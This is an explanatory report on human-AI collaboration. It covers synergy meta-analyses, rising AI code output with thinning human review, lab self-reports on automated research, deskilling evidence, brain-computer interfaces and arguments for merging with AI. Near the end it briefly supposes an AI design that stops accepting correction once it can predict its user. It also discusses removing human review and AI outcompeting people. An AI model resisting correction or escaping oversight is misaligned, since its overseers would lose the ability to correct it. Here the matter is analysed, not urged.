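The first large test of synergy outside chess was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from over 100 experiments. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict and don't generate text. Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.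 Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, as in chess.

Their 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. It draws 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 70 per cent of people working alone. The pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

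Only 171 of the 1,955 results compare the human-AI pair with AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. This comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because when a person and a system are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that score. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

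In the newer of two largely separate sets of studies, people gained most from AI when it was the stronger partner. In the older set, the pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. As AI improves, people may therefore benefit more from working with it while contributing less to the joint result.

Pairs did better on both measures when they divided the work. This makes sense, since a doctor who examines the patient while the system reads the X-ray has fewer disagreements to settle. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Most of the comparisons also provide little evidence about what happens after months of practice.

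### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, with output measured by the number of merged pull requests.

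Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Only part of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been. The immediate gain was only about 12 per cent, and the rest came with continued use. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods may understate an effect that grows over time.

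The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of changes is a rough measure of what a company gets from its programmers, and the study doesn't show how much the extra code was worth. This company also had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. In its older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

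Reviewers could not keep up, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On these figures, the number of changes with a human review more than doubled, but the number without one grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

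Faults did not visibly increase. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss defects that take longer to appear and code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

Other programmers have accepted AI-assisted work with little checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

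The company's figures show augmentation in the amount of work people completed, but they can't establish synergy because nobody measured what the AI tools would have produced without the developers. The figures also show that a person can remain in the process while doing less of the thinking. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely or hardly at all, and the records look the same either way.

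### What the AI laboratories report about themselves

The companies that build the most capable systems also use them for their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour in its research organisation.

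People were still involved in much of this work. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. But some interventions may not have been necessary, since a researcher may step in to save time or because they have changed their mind about what they want. To measure what people added, OpenAI would have to give agents the same tasks with and without help.

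Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate measures who takes the initiative, so we can't compare it directly with OpenAI's figure for interventions.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported all these figures themselves, and both sell the systems they describe. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and warns that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its figures for coding and agent use.

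The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which says Claude writes over 80 per cent of its code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the time. If writing and reviewing each take half of a ten-hour job, making the writing ten times faster cuts the job to five and a half hours. However fast the writing gets, the job can't take less than five hours unless people review faster or review less. The better the AI gets, the more a company can gain by removing the human step, even if that step still catches mistakes.

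People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents write. This may also change, because OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision.

### Whether doctors lose skill

A human and an AI can perform well together while the human gets worse at working alone. Researchers can detect this only by testing people without the AI after they have used it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into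 cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then active on some days and off on others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

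With AI, the rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent. This is higher than the rate without AI in the same months, though the gap is small enough to be chance, but lower than the 28.4 per cent the doctors had achieved before they had the tool. If the fall was a real loss of skill, the AI was only partly offsetting a problem it had caused. Trials that compare examinations with and without AI could then exaggerate its benefits, because doctors in both groups would be used to having it.

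But detection may have fallen for other reasons. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people from the waiting list. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill and calls this one an early signal.

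A Norwegian trial tested what happens when the tool is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

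| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the period before the doctors had the tool and the period after they stopped using it.

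This doesn't rule out a loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors would also normally have improved between the first and last periods, which were well over a year apart on average. The tool might have slowed their learning without making them worse than when they began.

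The two results could also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the tool. In that case the doctors would have kept the underlying skill and lost a habit of attention, which they could recover.

In a Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after they began using AI and found that their adenoma detection rates without it did not fall. Doctors who already found the most adenomas learned faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, so growing experience could hide some harm caused by the tool.

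### Students who never learn the skill

Unlike the experienced doctors, who learned their job before they used AI, students may come to depend on it before they have developed any skill. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. One group used a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving the answer, and a third had only their books and notes.

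Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version did 127 per cent better. All of them then took an exam without help. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

This experiment provides stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study because the researchers randomly assigned classes to the different kinds of help. It shows that students can perform well with AI while learning poorly, and that the design of the tool matters. Even the tutoring version, which more than doubled performance during practice, left students no better than the others at working alone. But the experiment covered only a few sessions in one subject, so we don't know whether the students would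 have caught up later.

### Telling benefit from dependence

To distinguish mutual benefit from dependence, a study would need to measure the person before using AI, the person and AI together, the AI alone, and the person without AI afterward. None of these studies took all four measurements.

| Study | AI alone? | Person later without AI? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | In 171 results | No | People gain from AI; on average, the pair is worse than the better partner |
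| He and colleagues | No | No | More output with AI; can't separate benefit from dependence |
| OpenAI | No | No | People still intervene; can't show whether they need the AI or it needs them |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Yes, between days with AI | Possible dependence, with other explanations open |
| Pedersen and colleagues | No | Yes, after AI had gone | A temporary benefit for beginners and no clear dependence |
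| Bastani and colleagues | No | Yes, straight after practice | Dependence on the ordinary chatbot, at least for a short time |

Mutualism requires both partners to benefit, so even a clear gain for the person would not establish it, and none of the studies measured a benefit to the AI system itself. The firms that sell AI do benefit. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. If the extra code is worth more than the tool costs, the company and its supplier both gain.

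None of the results amounts to obligate dependence. The Polish doctors still found adenomas without AI, and the software company could go back to its old pace if it lost its tools. Going back would get harder if its programmers no longer understood the code, or if new ones had never learned to write code unaided. To find out whether this had happened, the company would have to make its programmers work without AI from time to time, as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

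## Brain-computer interfaces

The programmers, doctors and students in these studies used AI systems through ordinary screens and keyboards. A brain-computer interface replaces some of this equipment with a direct link to the brain. This could let a person and an AI system work together much more closely if typing and speaking are the main things slowing them down. It would help much less if the person spends most of the time deciding what to type or say.

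### How an interface reads and writes

Reading signals from the brain and writing signals to it are separate tasks, and a device that can do one may be unable to do the other. Implants that let people move a cursor or speak do so by reading brain signals.

News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants to say* describes the first participant in a trial by the American company Paradromics, a 68-year-old woman with a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. She can still try to speak, but listeners struggle to understand her. When she tries to say a "p", the device works in four steps:

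1. More than 400 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons.
2. A thin wire under the skin carries the signals to a transmitter in her chest, which sends them to a computer.
3. A decoder, a program that has learned which patterns of activity go with which speech sounds, estimates the sound she is trying to make. It then works out which words, and which sentence, best fit the series of sounds.
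4. The computer shows the sentence on a screen or reads it aloud.

The decoder can learn quickly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports on a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain. After 30 minutes of practice, the decoder got 99.6 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 50. The next day, after another 1.4 hours, it got 90.2 per cent right from a vocabulary of 125,000. With more practice, accuracy held at 97.5 per cent more than eight months after surgery.

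Some of this accuracy comes from the decoder's information about English, so the finished sentence is partly a prediction. If the signals fit "bat" and "pat" equally well, the decoder will choose "bat" after "the cricketer swung his".

A device usually writes to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through an implant while other electrodes gave him a sense of touch from the robotic hand. He moved objects about twice as fast with the sense of touch as without it. Other implants detect the start of an epileptic seizure and send a pulse intended to stop it. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, plans a vision implant called Blindsight, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.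 These devices produce sensations or change the brain's rhythms, but none of them writes facts or ideas to the brain.

Jiang also doubts that a device could ever upload a physical skill instantly. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors, so copying it into someone with different hands would not produce the same playing. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write factual knowledge directly into the brain.

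### Where to put the sensor

Bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals, so most companies put their electrodes inside the head. The closer an electrode is to a neuron, the clearer the signal and, in general, the riskier the operation.

| Sensor | Risk | Coverage | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in brain tissue (Neuralink, Paradromics) | Brain surgery, tissue damage and scarring | A few millimetres deep, usually in one area | Clearest; can pick out single neurons |
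| Electrodes on the brain's surface (Precision Neuroscience) | Surgery through the skull, but nothing enters the brain tissue | As much of the surface as the electrodes cover | Combined activity of many neurons |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel (Synchron) | No opening in the skull, but possible clots or damage to the vessel | Areas beside a large enough vessel | Weaker; enough for simple commands |
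| Ultrasound (Merge Labs, Bridge Neurotech) | Low if it works from outside the skull | Potentially almost the whole brain | Indirect and slower, because it follows blood flow |

Paradromics claims that its device carries over 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials and 100 to 200 times Synchron's. That would put Neuralink at 10 to 20 bits per second and Synchron at 1 to 2. These figures come from a competitor, but the gap between Neuralink and Synchron is to be expected from the positions of their electrodes.

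Surface electrodes perform better than their place in the table suggests. They let a woman communicate at 78 words a minute, one of the fastest speech results so far. They can also be stable. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual with ALS*, a participant operated a computer with six spoken commands for three months. The decoder was not retrained during that time, and its median accuracy was 90.59 per cent.

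Implanted electrodes can move, or scar tissue can form around them. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a robot sewed Neuralink's fine threads into the motor cortex of its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Within weeks, some threads had pulled out of the tissue, and engineers had to change the software to make up for the lost signals.

A brain implant can stop working for its user even when the device has no fault. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with ALS who used an implant at home for seven years. She relied on it more as she lost control of her eye-tracking device, then less from the sixth year. She stopped using it after her brain signals weakened and made it unreliable. People with ALS can come to depend on an interface for communication and then lose it as the disease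 progresses.

### Peer-reviewed results for typing and speech

In 2018, *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* reported that three people had operated an unmodified tablet through implanted electrodes. Three years later, Willett and colleagues asked a man with a paralysed hand to imagine writing letters with a pen. He produced 90 characters (about 18 words) a minute, and about 6 per cent of the characters were wrong before automatic correction.

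Decoding attempted speech is faster. The first decoder to work for someone with speech paralysis, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words. Two years later, a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute (Brown University, 2023), compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man with ALS* puts the error rate of this system, and of a faster one that used surface electrodes, at around 25 per cent.

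The strongest evidence of everyday use comes from the man with 256 electrodes. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job.

| Method | Participants | Words a minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 1 | about 18 | about 6% of characters |
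| Attempted speech, electrodes in tissue, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Attempted speech, surface electrodes, 2023 | 1 | 78 | about 25% of words |
| Attempted speech at home, 2026 | 1 | 56 | under 1% of words in formal tests |

In the formal tests, he had to say words shown on a screen. In daily use, he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. At 56 words a minute, his 1.96 million words would take about 580 hours, so he was speaking for only about 15 per cent of the time he used the device. He also used it to control his computer.

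Small differences in error rates matter, because one wrong word can spoil a sentence. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors fell at random, about 90 per cent of such sentences would have no errors at a 1 per cent error rate, compared with only about 5 per cent at a 23.8 per cent error rate. For this patient, that improvement would be well worth slowing from 62 words a minute to 56.

All these speech systems required the person to try to move the mouth and throat. Inner speech, in which someone only imagines the words, is harder to decode. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues studied it in four people with paralysis. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got 26 to 54 per cent of the words wrong. Inner speech would be less tiring than attempted speech, but a decoder might also pick up words the person meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that kept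 the decoder locked until the user imagined a password. The system recognised the password more than 98 per cent of the time.

### What companies reported in 2026

By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026). Paradromics has begun its first human trial of speech decoding.

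Synchron had implanted its device in ten people in Australia and the United States by 2025. In the American trial, which had six participants, the device caused no deaths or lasting disability in the first year. The US regulator cleared Precision's implant in 2025, but only for up to 30 days of implantation. In China, a Beijing programme had implanted its Beinao-1 surface device in three people by March 2025, and a team in Shanghai implanted flexible threads in a man who had lost all four limbs.

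Neuralink has announced several results without peer-reviewed papers to support them. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's figure of 40 words a minute for participants who typed by imagining finger movements. In September, Neuralink released a 23-second video in which Kenneth Schock, a man with ALS, imagined saying "I love you" and a computer spoke the words in a copy of his old voice. The Russian report *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* emphasizes that the implant doesn't read spontaneous thoughts, because the user has to imagine speaking on purpose. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data were still pending. The company's video provides very little evidence of accuracy or speed because it shows only one short phrase.

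On 28 October, Neuralink reported that one participant in its speech trial, VOICE, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the company had not said what kind of test this was or how stable the results were. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, mainly to count harms from the device or the surgery during the first year, with speech performance as a secondary measure.

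*让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) asks whether 75 was an average or a peak, and argues that the man with 3,800 hours at home provides more valuable evidence. At a 5.8 per cent error rate, only about half of his 11-word sentences would be free of errors. Still, if the figures prove accurate, they are impressive for a wireless device in its first week, since the decoder usually improves with practice.

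Neuralink's engineers have also written software that lets a VOICE participant call up an AI agent based on Grok, a model from another of Musk's companies, without using hands or voice. This greatly increases the independence of someone who can't type. But the agent receives the same kind of request it would get from a keyboard, so the implant doesn't make the agent any more a part of the user's thinking.

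### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs wants to reach far more of the brain with much less surgery. In its launch post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company says this requires increasing bandwidth and brain coverage "by several orders of magnitude". Its founders include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. Altman and Musk both hope people will eventually merge with AI.

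Merge's first line of research uses ultrasound. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show how fast the blood is flowing and in which direction. Active neurons draw more blood, so a computer can infer which parts of the brain are active. Norman said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* that ultrasound can image deep structures with a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. This kind of ultrasound can cover a large area, but blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neural activity. A speaker can produce several sounds in one second, so the method is poorly suited to following speech.

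Merge hopes to get a faster and clearer signal by putting proteins into neurons to make their activity detectable by ultrasound. The company has not said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory suggests gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might sit under the skull, on top of the membrane that covers the brain, in which case patients would still need surgery and perhaps a permanent genetic change to the brain. Alex Blania, another founder of Merge, expects the work to take many years.

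Merge announced $252 million in funding in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company is participating in the round but gives no amount. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, credits OpenAI with the largest share. This may be right, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Fintool's *OpenAI Bets $252M on Altman's Brain-Computer Startup, Challenging Musk's Neuralink* (2026) wrongly credits OpenAI with the whole sum. OpenAI also says it will work with Merge on AI models for science and other tools to speed up progress. It expects high-bandwidth interfaces to benefit from AI that can interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals.

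Bridge Neurotech, whose founder previously worked with Norman and Aflalo, is trying to use ultrasound entirely from outside the skull. Bridge and the ultrasound chip maker Butterfly Network said in a joint announcement that Bridge was recruiting for its first human study. If this approach works, healthy people would have much less reason to refuse an interface. But bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound, and Bridge has not yet shown that it can overcome this well enough to control a computer.

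### The estimate of 10 bits a second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister addressed whether a better connection to a computer would let people think with it at its speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) surveys how much information people express in tasks from typing to memory contests, and reports rates of about 10 bits per second in very different activities.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who picks one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because ten such questions are enough to identify it. English text carries about 1 bit per character, since earlier letters make the next one easy to guess. A fast typist who enters 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces 10 characters a second, or about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because it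 doesn't change the text.

Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for speech sounds and about 13 for words. The figure for sounds is higher because it accounts less for how predictable the words are. Conversation at 160 words a minute and 5 bits a word also comes to about 13 bits per second.

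| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech implant at 56 words a minute | about 5 |
| Computer mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fast typing | about 10 |
| Conversation, counted in words | about 13 |
| Conversation, counted in speech sounds | about 39 |
| One human eye to the brain | about 10 million |
| All the senses together | about 1 billion |
| An ordinary office network cable | about 1 billion |

The figures for the senses come from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reports Zheng and Meister's estimate for the total. The network cable carries about 100 million times as much information per second as a person expresses. Reading a 100,000-word novel aloud takes more than ten hours, while one computer can send the text to another in a few milliseconds. If implants could close that gap, a person might share ideas with an AI system almost as fast as two copies of a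 model share what they have learned.

### Why more electrodes need not mean faster thought

Jiang separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much raw signal a device can record, how many different brain states a decoder can distinguish in that signal, and how quickly the person can form a message and confirm that they mean it. Recording more signal improves the other two only up to a point. Neurotech Reports' *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market* describes a planned surface implant with 65,000 electrodes but only 1,024 channels, so even the raw signal would not grow in proportion to the number of electrodes.

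Suppose someone takes four seconds to decide on a sentence and six seconds to say it. An interface that sent the finished sentence instantly would cut the total from ten seconds to four, so it could make the person at most two and a half times as fast, however many electrodes it had. The gain would be smaller if the person planned one sentence while saying another. If the two steps overlapped completely, the interface would cut the time per sentence only from six seconds to four. The gain would be far larger for a paralysed person who spends a minute spelling out the same sentence, so early improvements in implants can change lives without implying that progress will continue at the same rate.

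Jiang offers a biological reason why deciding may be hard to speed up. Brains evolved to control bodies, and muscles work on much the same timescale in all mammals. Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. Our ancestors would have gained little from forming intentions thousands of times faster than any body could act on them, so human brains are unlikely to work that fast, but nobody has measured how fast plans form when no body has to carry them out.

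The main weakness of using the 10-bit estimate as a limit on interfaces is that Zheng and Meister measured people who were typing, talking or moving, so their figures can't rule out faster thought that the body fails to express. Implants could test this, because if the body is the bottleneck, users should eventually overtake healthy speakers and typists. On Neuralink's own figures, one participant has exceeded 10 bits per second with a cursor, slightly above the usual range for a mouse, but no speech implant has come close to 160 words a minute. These results could reflect either a limit on thought or the immaturity of the devices. Musk has predicted that output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

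Paradromics claims a data rate of 200 bits per second for its brain-computer interface. The company obtained this figure by playing tones to sheep and decoding from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The test shows how much information the device can carry, but not how fast a person could communicate through it, because the sheep only had to listen and did not have to compose messages.

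Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, object that the estimate applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They argue that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Someone who catches a ball makes one simple decision, but the brain also adjusts dozens of muscles from moment to moment. A device that read more of those adjustments could make a prosthetic limb move much more smoothly, but it would help less with discussing a plan with an AI system, which depends on deliberate choices.

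The estimate also doesn't measure how much work a message can start. "Book the same hotel as last year" conveys few bits, but an assistant that knows the user's history can act on it. Indicating the best of 1,024 drafts takes only 10 bits, although reading them all would take days. A person can therefore direct a much faster system through a slow channel if the system understands the context. Better shared context requires no surgery and might do more for cognitive integration than a faster implant.

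An AI system could also get round the limit by predicting what the user is about to say, as speech decoders already do with single words. But the brain prepares many words that a person decides not to use, and a device that records more of its activity will pick up more of them. Jiang argues that decoded activity counts as communication only when the person recognises and authorises it, but checking also takes time. If an AI system composed ten sentences a second from someone's half-formed thoughts, the user would be approving sentences faster than they could read them, as some code reviewers do with code changes.

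## Merging with AI

When an AI system writes faster than its user can read, the user must either slow it down or let it send unchecked text. Some people in the technology industry hope to escape this choice by merging with AI. If the person and the system were one agent, the system's sentences would be the user's own thoughts and would need no approval. Supporters also think that merging could save humanity from being outcompeted, because people would be part of the AI they would otherwise compete with.

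### The case made by Musk and Altman

The fullest version of the case for merging with AI appears in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay for which the writer Tim Urban interviewed Elon Musk. Musk expected AI to far surpass people, and he had given up trying to persuade others not to build it. He feared that AI would be separate from us, because he thought an AI that was "other" would be more likely to turn on people. He said people might then end up like house cats, which he called a good outcome.

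Musk's remedy was a faster connection between people and AI. He argued that because people type so slowly, an AI would go ahead without them. A fast enough link would let the AI join the brain as a third layer, beside the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of what we call thinking. Musk expected the AI's ideas to feel like one's own, just as people feel that they themselves are hungry, not their limbic system.

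Sam Altman gave a simpler argument that December in his blog post *The Merge*. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other. He was less particular than Musk about the method, suggesting that people might put electrodes in their brains or just become very close friends with a chatbot.

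Put together, the two arguments have five premises:

1. AI will greatly surpass human intelligence, and nobody will prevent this.
2. If people and AI remain separate parties, they will probably come into conflict, and people will lose.
3. If people are part of the AI, there is no second party to compete with.
4. A fast enough interface would make people part of the AI.
5. Enough people can have such an interface before superintelligence arrives.

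The premise about conflict is too strong, because trade, a treaty or a cap on AI capabilities might each prevent a war. Merging might not prevent one, since humans already belong to a single species and have still fought many wars over which of them should be dominant.

Musk's answer to this is to spread the power widely. He told Urban that "if everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great", because no single Superman could then overpower the rest. Spreading power works only if defending is about as easy as attacking. If each of a billion merged people had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63 per cent.

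Altman believed that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He added that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. But someone struggling to resist an algorithm has different interests from it, so his difficulty is better evidence of two parties in conflict than of one merged agent.

Brain interfaces also seem likely to spread too slowly to keep up with AI. In 2017, Musk thought that people without disabilities could use one in about 8 to 10 years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied that this was not going to happen. By October 2026, about a hundred people had received implants in clinical trials. If that number doubled every year, it would take more than 23 years to reach a billion. Altman's company, Merge Labs, thinks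 about its work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Yet in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten.

Headbands that read brain activity could spread faster than implants because they need no surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI systems by thinking. She imagines that by 2030 a company will have started work on devices that write to the brain, and that by 2035 an AI will feel like another limb. Her evidence comes from her new employer, Conduit, which uses brain recordings to predict what people wrote and becomes more accurate as it collects more recordings. But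 accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours recorded, so the gain from increasing 1,000 hours to 10,000 would take an increase to 100,000 hours to repeat.

### Using brain data to align AI

An interface could also help people without making them part of an AI. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long (2021) distinguishes three possible uses: enhancing people, for instance by giving them a new sense; merging them with AI; and supplying data about the brain that developers could use to align AI systems. The first two would require devices that write to the brain as well as read from it. Supplying data requires only reading, which might be possible with sensors outside the skull.

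Brain data could be useful because people reveal little of what they want when they rate an AI system's answers. Someone who approves or rejects an answer every 30 seconds supplies at most 60 bits of information in half an hour, and ratings from 1 to 10 would raise that to about 200 bits at most. A commenter on Long's post suggests reading many reactions from the brain at once, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting an answer is. Fifteen of these ratings per answer would supply up to about 3,000 bits, but few people could work out fifteen separate reactions by introspection.

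Long also suggests training a model to imitate both a person's sentences and the brain activity behind them, so that it learns to think about the sentences as a person would. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* adds the idea of studying how the brain produces moral emotions.

None of this is ready to use. Researchers would first have to learn which signals correspond to which feelings, and some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain. Facial expressions and heart rate are cheaper to record, but the safety researchers Long spoke to didn't know of anyone using even those. More data could also make some systems less safe. Under one proposed design, an AI accepts correction because it is uncertain what its user wants, and it would stop accepting correction once it could predict the user accurately.

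If these problems have solutions, brain data could make an AI a better partner for people, but the person and the AI would still be separate.

### Whether merging is more than faster interaction

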